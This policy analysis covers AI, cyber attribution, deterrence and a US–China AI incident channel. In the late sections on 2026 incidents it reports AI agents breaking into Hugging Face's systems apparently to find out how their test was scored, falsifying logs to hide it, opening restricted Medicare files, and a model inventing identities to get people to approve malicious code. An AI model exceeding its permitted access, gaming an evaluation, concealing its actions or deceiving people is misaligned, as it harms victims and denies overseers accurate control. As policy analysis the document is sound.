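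The process does not escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on how often suspects attack relative to one another. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. Even so, the result is a reason not to try to deter one rival at a time. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 US defence strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. They argue that this encourages others to attack, which makes China and Russia less suspect.

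The model also predicts that a forger will imitate a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to recognise. The 2018 Olympics attack, which was disguised as North Korean, fits this well. The model does not include AI, but AI could strengthen the effect by giving more groups the skill to mount serious attacks, since each newly capable group makes all the others a little less suspect.

An important limit of the model is that the game ends once the defender retaliates, so a country that is wrongly punished cannot hit back. This helps explain why giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence in the model. In a real crisis, the risk of counter-retaliation would be a large part of L. The model therefore explains a good deal about when deterrence fails, but little about how a conflict grows afterwards.

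### When better detection backfires

In the model, most improvements in attribution help the defender. The defender always gains from fewer false alarms and from noticing more attacks whose source is clear, but it can lose by noticing more attacks whose source is unclear.

In one example from the paper, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of each country's attacks. When it sees an attack that looks Israeli, it is 76% sure that Israel is responsible, and when it sees one that looks Saudi, it is certain that Saudi Arabia is. So it retaliates after either kind of attack. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

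Iran then improves its monitoring and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Deterrence unravels in four steps:

1. An attack that looks Saudi may now be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment and attacks whenever it can.
3. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli. Because there are now more of them, Iran becomes less than 75% sure about attacks that look Israeli, and stops retaliating after those as well.
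4. Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity.

The other example has a single attacker, North Korea. The United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but it finds the code in just a quarter of their attacks. When the code is missing, American officials now wonder whether it is a false alarm, and they retaliate half as often as before. North Korea responds by attacking at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%.

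Baliga and colleagues chose these numbers to show that better information can backfire, not to estimate how often it does. But the Iranian example resembles the noisy AI attack frameworks that Google found, which are easier to notice than to attribute. Defenders who detect many more such attacks without learning who ran them could become less willing to retaliate for any of them.

As a remedy, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an essay by the same three researchers, recommends committing in advance to hard retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. In the model, a defender who can commit to the best such policy faces fewer attacks from everyone. The defender should also concentrate on the rivals it can most easily deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. If AI means that fewer attacks have a clear origin, a defender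 following this policy will retaliate hard less often.

### The case that ambiguity restrains

Many researchers on covert conflict think ambiguity helps keep the peace. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018), a book of historical case studies, that rivals often cooperate to keep a covert intervention out of public view. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. US officials knew but kept quiet, because public knowledge would have brought pressure to widen the war.

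In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan applies a similar argument to hacking. Secrecy and plausible deniability make it easier for leaders to show restraint and let tensions ease. A government may also avoid attacking a network because it would lose access that is valuable for spying.

Survey experiments support the same conclusion. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that had the same effects but used different means. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. In another experiment, with about 950 Americans, the attacker's denial lowered respondents' preference for escalation by about 14 points on a 100-point scale.

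The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reports an online experiment in which 800 respondents chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time, though this seemed to depend on the state's type of government. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* describes experiments in which respondents could choose among many responses to a military crisis. When they chose cyber operations, they were trying to calm the conflict more than half the time.

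The same work summarises research finding that actual cyber conflict between states has typically not led to escalation. Brandon Valeriano co-wrote the studies it cites for both the surveys and the historical record, so the two kinds of evidence are less independent than they look.

### Whether AI-enabled attacks could rival physical force

The historical record may look reassuring only because cyberattacks have been weak. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is removing the limits that kept them weak.

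They think a cyber weapon needs three qualities to change how states behave. Leaders must be able to use it when they want (speed), it must seriously damage something vital (intensity), and it must work reliably and repeatedly (control). Attackers have rarely managed all three. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls this the "subversive trilemma", because a gain in one tends to reduce the other two. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, its cyberattacks on communications and energy were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly.

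According to Bahrami and colleagues, the trilemma comes mainly from the limits of human operators. AI agents could watch many networks at once, adapt when a target changes its software, and find new flaws as defenders fix old ones. An attacker could then stay ready to strike and could repeat the attack.

The damage might also last longer. An agent with weeks of access could quietly corrupt the backups that victims use to restore their systems, and those backups are the reason people usually treat the effects of hacking as reversible. Even temporary damage could add up if the attacker causes it faster than the victim repairs it. Suppose attackers disable 12 electricity substations a day and repair crews restore 10. After 30 days, 60 would be out of service.

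Cyberattacks can cause physical damage. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, one destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of step. Replacing the largest transformers takes 18 months to three years. In theory, AI agents could attack such equipment at many sites at once.

AI also helps defenders, as Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 68%. Bahrami and colleagues still think attackers have the advantage for now, because an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything and follow purchasing and compliance rules.

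There is less evidence that anyone has used AI in this way. Bahrami and colleagues concede that there is no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI. Their main case is a series of operations against Iran between 2021 and 2025, all of which they attribute to Israel. One disabled about 80% of the country's petrol stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70% in December 2023. In June 2022, hackers caused a fire at a steel plant.

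The case has several weaknesses:

- Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues (2025), in *From Protest to Power Plant*, describe the steel attack as the work of Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israel group that claims to be independent. They note that nobody has confirmed any state's involvement.
- The paper infers that Israel needed AI because people could not keep watch over so many networks. It does not show what AI did in these attacks.
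- It finds no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour, so the attacks did not have the political effect that would make them strategic weapons.
- The attackers limited the damage on purpose. They left some petrol stations working, warned the emergency services, and checked cameras to make sure that the floor of the steel plant was clear.

The operations show that hackers can do serious damage repeatedly, but also that capable attackers may take care to avoid deaths. Four of the five authors work for AI security companies, including Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for attacking networks, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that such tools matter.

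### Less time to find the culprit

Speed could make retaliation against the wrong party more likely even if each attack does only moderate harm. The decision rule compares striking now with doing nothing, but a victim can also wait for better evidence.

In the earlier example, where the victim is 67% sure and L = B, striking at once brings an average gain of one third of B. If an investigation is certain to establish whether the suspect is guilty, waiting brings an average gain of two thirds of B, minus whatever harm the attacker does in the meantime. So waiting is better as long as that harm is less than a third of B. This condition is easy to meet if the attacker needs weeks to prepare each new intrusion, but harder if AI agents can break into hundreds of organisations in the time that investigators need.

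Generous and colleagues fear that AI-enabled gray-zone activity could turn a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the steps in between. They give no example, but their point is useful because those steps normally give governments time to find out what happened. AI may also speed up investigations, so the risk depends on whether it speeds up attackers more.

### Threats to nuclear command systems

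Leaders would have the most reason to act quickly if they feared losing their nuclear deterrent. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) examines how this could happen during a conventional war. A government that thinks hackers are about to disable its nuclear forces may feel it must use those forces before losing them, whether or not the hackers could actually disable them.

Acton identifies three ways a government could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. It could mistake spying for an attack. Malware meant for other military systems could spread to nuclear ones. Or a third party could break in, and the government could blame the opponent it was already facing.

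Better attribution would prevent only the last of these mistakes. A government could correctly identify the intruder and still misjudge the intruder's purpose, because access gained for spying can often be used for sabotage. AI agents could cause more such incidents if they search many networks without distinguishing the ones that support nuclear forces.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that concentrating nuclear command in a few central points gives states an incentive to escalate deliberately, and that complex networks serving both nuclear and conventional forces make accidental escalation more likely. Lonergan also treats nuclear command as a narrow exception to the general finding that cyber operations do not escalate.

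*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested such fears in a wargame with 580 players. The researchers varied whether players had a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system and whether their own system had a weakness. They wanted to know whether uncertainty about the technology would lead to pre-emptive attacks or restraint, and whether confidence in it would lead to escalation.

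Fear of weaknesses in their own system did not immediately push players towards using nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who trusted their ability to hack the other side, because they planned more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Weaknesses in their own system also encouraged some players to delegate or automate the decision to launch, which makes an accident more likely.

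Confidence made players more aggressive, which is evidence against the assumption that uncertainty is the main problem. If AI makes cyber weapons as reliable as Bahrami and colleagues expect, it would create the same confidence. An AI system that only seems reliable could have the same effect.

### Third parties and provoked wars

Blaming an opponent for a third party's attack, the mistake that worries Acton, may become more likely as more groups learn to attack critical infrastructure. Derbyshire and colleagues describe how hacktivists, who hack for political causes, have moved since 2022 from blocking websites to interfering with industrial equipment.

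In 2023 an anti-Israel group called CyberAv3ngers, reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, attacked industrial controllers in several Western countries and cut off water to 180 customers in Ireland for two days. In 2024 a pro-Ukrainian group, OneFist, claimed to have disrupted Russian power plants. Many such claims are exaggerated, and neither attack led to war. The victim of such an attack still has to decide whether the group works for a government or merely shares its aims.

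The skill an attack required used to help victims judge whether a government was behind it. Derbyshire and colleagues note that learning to attack industrial equipment is expensive for any group without outside support, such as a state's. If AI lowers that cost, victims who still treat skill as a sign of state involvement will blame governments too often.

A third party might also try to start a war between two others. It would have to raise the victim's suspicion above the threshold at which the victim strikes. With L = 4B, a victim who thought there was a 50% chance that A was responsible would hold back, because seeing A's easily copied style would raise its suspicion only to 67%. A victim who began at 80% would reach 89% and strike. Easy forgery therefore weakens the clue, but the clue can still trigger a strike in a crisis, when suspicion is already high. If B has grown as well, an even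 weaker forgery will be enough.

### Which findings depended on weak attacks

The historical record of cyber conflict is the least reliable evidence of how governments would respond to stronger attacks. Governments have seldom gone to war over intrusions that killed nobody and caused damage they could repair. According to an article in War on the Rocks, cyberattacks seem easier both to use and to tolerate because they destroy little. A blackout lasting weeks would be much harder to tolerate. The record remains relevant for spying and theft, which make up most of the AI-run intrusions that investigators have documented.

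The survey by Kreps and Schneider avoids this weakness because it compared attacks with equal effects. If people do judge hacking less harshly than bombing, some restraint should remain even when hacking does more damage. But Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that support for air strikes rose sharply when a cyberattack had killed Americans instead of causing economic harm. Attribution that both political parties accepted also increased support for retaliation, though by less.

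So a deadly cyberattack could bring strong public pressure for military action, though perhaps less than a bombing that killed as many people. But these surveys asked ordinary citizens about imaginary events, and leaders may not follow public opinion. One precedent for answering hackers with force is from 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed hackers working for Hamas, with which it was already in conflict.

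Carson's argument depends more on what the victim knows than on how strong the attack is. Washington could keep quiet about the Soviet pilots because it knew who they were. Neither side had to guess what the other was doing, and both could work to limit the fighting. The argument should still hold when an attacker denies responsibility but expects the victim to see through the denial. It applies much less when the victim does not know who attacked, because the victim cannot reach an understanding with an unidentified opponent. AI may therefore help restrain conflict if it mainly makes denials more believable, but it removes the basis for that restraint if it hides the attacker altogether.

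Lonergan's breathing room depends on time. Deniability lets leaders postpone a response, but they will not want to if more damage follows every hour.

Baliga and colleagues' result applies to severe attacks as well as weak ones, because suspicion spreads across more suspects whenever more groups can attack. Weaker deterrence is therefore the most likely consequence of uncertain attribution, especially between nuclear powers, where a mistaken strike could be catastrophic and leaders need to be almost certain who attacked. The risk of striking the wrong party is greater when the suspect is too weak to retaliate effectively, or when leaders believe that they would lose something irreplaceable by waiting, most clearly a nuclear deterrent.

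## Intrusions by AI agents that no state ordered, and the US–China incident channel

In Baliga and colleagues' model, someone chooses every attack, even if the defender cannot tell who. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of a company and a government, and no state is known to have ordered either intrusion.

### Two break-ins and the search for their source

From July 11 to 13, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, whose hacking ability it had been testing. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 agents. METR investigated independently and concluded in August that the main aim of the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

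The Australian government took much longer to learn of the other intrusion. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it from an outside source on September 10, 84 days later. In both cases, the agents entered systems their developer had not meant them to access. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites that summer. Other developers have similar problems. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

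The Hugging Face attack should have been easy to trace by the standards of AI-run intrusions. OpenAI made the models, ran them and held the records, so no false name or stolen account hid their origin. Yet OpenAI did not identify its agents until a week after the attack ended, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. A foreign government in Hugging Face's place would have had to wait for OpenAI to investigate, then decide whether to believe the company.

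Like the scale of the attack, the agents' attempts to hide it could have misled an investigator. VOA reports that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators normally take concealment as a sign that an intruder knows he is doing wrong, but AI agents can now conceal their activity without any person wanting an attack.

Neither case tested how a rival would react. OpenAI is an American company, and the victims were another American company and the government of a close ally. Australia had little reason to think that Washington was attacking its health system. OpenAI's account was also fairly easy to believe because it embarrassed the company.

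### Why a true denial would not help

Suppose instead that a Chinese developer loses control of an agent during a test, and the agent opens files on an American health portal. American investigators trace the intrusion to the developer's servers. Beijing did not order it and may first hear of it from Washington. Beijing truthfully denies involvement, but it also denied any part in the GTG-1002 campaign, and American officials would expect a guilty government to say the same.

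Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, The Straits Times reports in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In China, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy also warns that the two powers, which already distrust each other deeply, could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

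Unlike in a false flag, investigators here correctly identify the machines, the company and the country, but each correct finding makes it look more likely that Beijing ordered the intrusion when it did not. Clearing Beijing would require proof that nobody gave an order, which the victim's logs cannot provide. The developer's records might provide it, since they should show the test's purpose and the agent's instructions, but they would come from a company in the suspect country.

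The timing of an explanation can make it more credible. A government that warns its rival before the rival has noticed anything gives up whatever a real spying operation would have gained. Suppose investigators start with even odds that an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose also that a guilty government would send such a warning in 5% of cases and an innocent one in 50%, because an innocent government often would not know about the intrusion in time. After a warning, the probability that the intrusion was deliberate is:

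(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 9%

If no warning comes, it is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 66%

The percentages are invented, but the second result shows a real problem. Once governments expect warnings from one another, a government that gives none looks guilty, even if the only reason is that its own companies have told it nothing. In the Medicare case, the government would have been silent for 84 days.

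A government's warning that an AI agent has escaped is much less credible if it comes after the victim has found the intruder. By then, a government that ordered the intrusion has no secret left to protect and can blame a runaway agent. That excuse becomes more believable as real escapes become more common.

### When an agent's conduct counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. The articles attribute conduct to a state based on the people or bodies behind it, regardless of whether a human or a machine carried out the final act.

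Article 4 covers a state's own organs, such as its army or an intelligence service. If a military cyber command runs an AI agent, the agent's intrusions are the state's, even if no officer chose the target. Under Article 7, an organ's acts are still the state's when the organ exceeds its instructions, so a government probably could not escape responsibility by showing that its military's AI agent had gone beyond its orders.

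A private company falls under Article 8, which requires that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high bar for this in 1986, in a case about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that financing and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough for the court. The state needed effective control of the operation in question. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the Commission prefers the stricter one.

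OpenAI's tests therefore do not count as acts of the United States just because the company has a contract with the Pentagon. A Chinese official might find this distinction unconvincing, and an American official might too if the developer supplied the PLA.

The table applies the rules to five situations.

| Situation | Main rule | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| An army or intelligence service runs the agent | Article 4 | Yes, even if no person chose the target |
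| A company runs the agent on a government's instructions | Article 8 | Yes, if the instructions cover that operation |
| A company loses control of the agent in its own test | None of the above | No |
| The government later adopts the company's intrusion as its own | Article 11 | Yes |
| The government knows of the intrusion and lets it continue | Duty to prevent harmful use of its territory | Possibly, for its own failure to act |

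The duty in the last row goes back to a 1949 International Court of Justice ruling in a case where the culprit was also unidentified. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It ruled that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

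The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this duty to cyber operations that have serious consequences for another state. Under the manual, a government can breach the duty by failing to stop an operation it should have known about, but most of its experts reject a general duty to prevent such operations. Not all governments accept that the duty binds them online. Britain wrote in 2021 that state practice did not yet support such a specific rule for cyberspace.

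On this reading, Washington would have had no clear duty to act in the Medicare case before it knew about the intrusion, and opening some files may not count as a serious consequence. The rule also gives governments a reason not to make AI companies report their accidents, because a government that learns about more intrusions takes on more duties to stop them.

### Three levels, and an agent that fits none of them

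*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* sets a legal test for each of its three questions. For technical attribution, several independent forensic clues must point to a system under a state's effective control. For operational attribution, a documented authorisation must identify the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Command attribution requires that the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps against its unlawful use.

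The paper tests this on three operations. It finds strong technical evidence for Stuxnet and for NotPetya, the 2017 malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. The evidence is weaker for Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China. None of the three has a public record of authorisation, so outsiders can't confirm the second or third level for any of them. A victim that waited for evidence at all three levels would hardly ever accuse anyone.

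The levels would be more useful as a vocabulary. An American official could say that a Chinese-made system had broken into a network, but that Washington had not established who deployed it or whether anyone ordered the intrusion. That would leave Beijing room to investigate and make it harder for the press to turn a technical finding into a charge of aggression, as it did with Panetta's speech about Saudi Aramco.

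But the proposal covers weapons that states deploy. In the Hugging Face case, the forensic clues lead to a system a company controls, the authorisation is a company's plan for a test, and there is no commander. The proposal's third test also comes from the statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and similar offences, not the copying of files from a website.

Nayak and colleagues draft a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for an autonomous cyber system whose deployment it has authorised, whether or not a person chose each target. The clause has the same gap, because no government authorised OpenAI's agents to do anything. It also covers only harm within the limits of the authorisation, so it would not cover a runaway agent that has left those limits.

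A rule for such agents would have to start with the developer. For every test that involves hacking, companies could keep the equivalent of an authorisation record, showing who started the test, with what instructions and within what limits. They could store it where the agents cannot alter it. Their government could then give the record to an injured state, which might still suspect a forgery but could check the record against its own logs.

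### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have opted for a simpler measure, a channel for telling each other about incidents. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game had wanted such a channel in 2025.

Official US–China talks on AI began in May 2024 and then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another round. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American aim at that point was different. Bessent spoke of best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from getting the models, according to Brookings (2026).

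Economic officials from both countries discussed early warning in September, when they met in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington (Hurriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on the incident channel in those meetings. Trump sounded less eager, writing before the summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

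The White House published its account late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own on September 26. The table compares the wording of the two accounts, as quoted by ChinaTechNews.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
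| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The difference in names is the most visible but matters least, because both names cover AI in general. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own term. The names could cause trouble later if another administration used "superintelligence" in its usual sense, because hardly any incident would then qualify.

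More importantly, neither government's text defined an incident, named an office to send or receive alerts, set a time limit or specified what an alert should contain. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) added nothing on these points. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An intrusion by a company's agent could fall under either arrangement, since the victim may not know at first whether it was a military operation or an accident.

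### From September to Shenzhen

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

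EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the alerts would concern incidents involving each country's own models. The channel would then mainly carry admissions from the country an agent came from, rather than enquiries from the victim. Bessent gave no starting date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert.

He had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on November 19 (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). At the meeting, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip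 row* reported no major breakthrough.

Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what they would be or when negotiations would begin (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The same day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed on a principle for military AI under which "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

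If both armies follow that principle and keep people in charge of major operations, an intrusion that an AI agent carried out alone is slightly more likely to be an accident. But neither side can verify the other's practice, and most espionage is not a major military operation. In the same interview, Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, which suggests how Washington might first interpret an intrusion by one.

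It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November has taken place. The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, but settling how to send an alert would take a working session of officials. A slow start would not mean that the plan had failed. The two governments agreed on a Board of Trade in May, but it first met only on November 13, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

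### Which incidents would set off an alert

Experts have suggested different triggers for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the two leaders.

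The table applies these ideas to the 2026 incidents as if the agent had come from one country and the victim had been in the other.

| Suggested trigger | An attack like the one on Hugging Face | An intrusion like the one into the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Alert | Alert |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | Probably no alert |
| Accident during AI research | Alert | Depends on what the agent was doing |
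| Effect on nuclear command | No alert | No alert |

A threshold based on harm would keep the number of alerts manageable, but it would leave out the incidents that are easiest to misread. A hospital shutdown is obvious, but an agent that quietly opens files in a government system looks like a spy, and the victim might discover it months later, during some other dispute. To prevent wrong accusations, it would be better to base the threshold on the kind of system the agent entered, and to set it lower for government, military and infrastructure networks than for everything else.

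Investment fund founder Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. A stolen model is a poor fit for the channel, because the thief may be the other government. The deliberate attacks that Sisson discusses raise a similar problem, unless the attacker is a criminal group that both governments want to stop. In September Bessent suggested that the dialogue could cover such groups as well as uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

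A government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to their own authorities. Then they could agree on when to tell each other. Without such rules, even a very fast hotline between the capitals would have gone unused from June 18 until OpenAI came forward about the Medicare portal. Each government could adopt reporting rules now, without the other's agreement.

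### Who picks up, and what they may reveal

Triolo expects that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government has announced such a team. The two sides also saw the purpose of the 2024 talks differently. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage specific risks, while China saw the talks more as one way to steady the whole relationship.

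Trade officials have since taken over much of the work. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reported around the May summit that the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating AI issues because they were already meeting regularly. That may have helped produce an agreement, since Bessent could raise AI with people he already knew. But a trade negotiator is not the obvious person to alert overnight that an agent is inside a power company's network.

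Deciding what to put in an alert is harder than deciding where to send it. For the alert to be useful, the sender would have to tell the victim which systems the agent had entered, how it got in, and how to recognise and remove it. Those details would expose what the model can do and how its developer lost control of it. They might also reveal a software flaw that the sender's own spies were using in the same networks. In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, many players wanted to use such access before they lost it, but the sender of an honest alert would give it up and get nothing in return.

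The recipient of a warning would also have to be discreet. If Beijing published an American warning, or used it to demand compensation, Washington might not send another. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

These sacrifices would make a full and early alert believable. A government that describes every way into a rival's network cannot easily go on spying through them. Reporting only that "an incident" has occurred would require little sacrifice, so it would prove little. The two governments will be tempted to agree on vague alerts because they are safer for both.

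### Lines that nobody answered

Sceptics of an incident channel can point to much in the record of earlier US–China hotlines. The two countries agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, US officials still spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. A defence line followed in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained that calls on such lines tended to go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his counterpart, and Beijing refused.

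China has also broken off contacts in protest. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments did not agree to resume them until their summit in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted that agreement among the summit's most successful outcomes from the White House's point of view.

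The closest precedent is a September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to hold regular talks about cybercrime. It included a hotline for problems with either side's requests for help. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement's central promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The hotline let officials raise individual cases, but it could not remove either government's motives for stealing.

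A country would have more reason to answer a call on an AI incident channel than on these lines. In 2023 the American caller wanted to explain an act of force, and Beijing could show its anger by not answering. A caller who reports a runaway agent tells the recipient where the agent is and how to stop it, so refusing the call would hurt the country that refused.

The advantage disappears when the victim makes the call. If Washington finds an agent in an American network and asks Beijing whether it came from a Chinese company, Beijing may not know, and if it ordered the intrusion, it will lie. It may also suspect that the question is a trick to learn about its AI programme. The channel is therefore likely to work much better for admitting accidents than for settling accusations. A state that is attacking on purpose will either not use it or use it to lie.

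Some sceptics favour talks even though they expect little from them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion covered by VOA that September's limited results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but an incident channel would not require either side to give up a model, a chip or a weapon.

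The more immediate danger is that one government will use the channel as leverage in trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip rules, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If the truce collapses, Beijing could suspend the AI talks, as it did the military talks in 2022. Each side would then also be more likely than usual to assume the worst about an intrusion. A line between two technical teams, with its own staff and rules, would be easier to keep out of trade disputes than one run by tariff negotiators.
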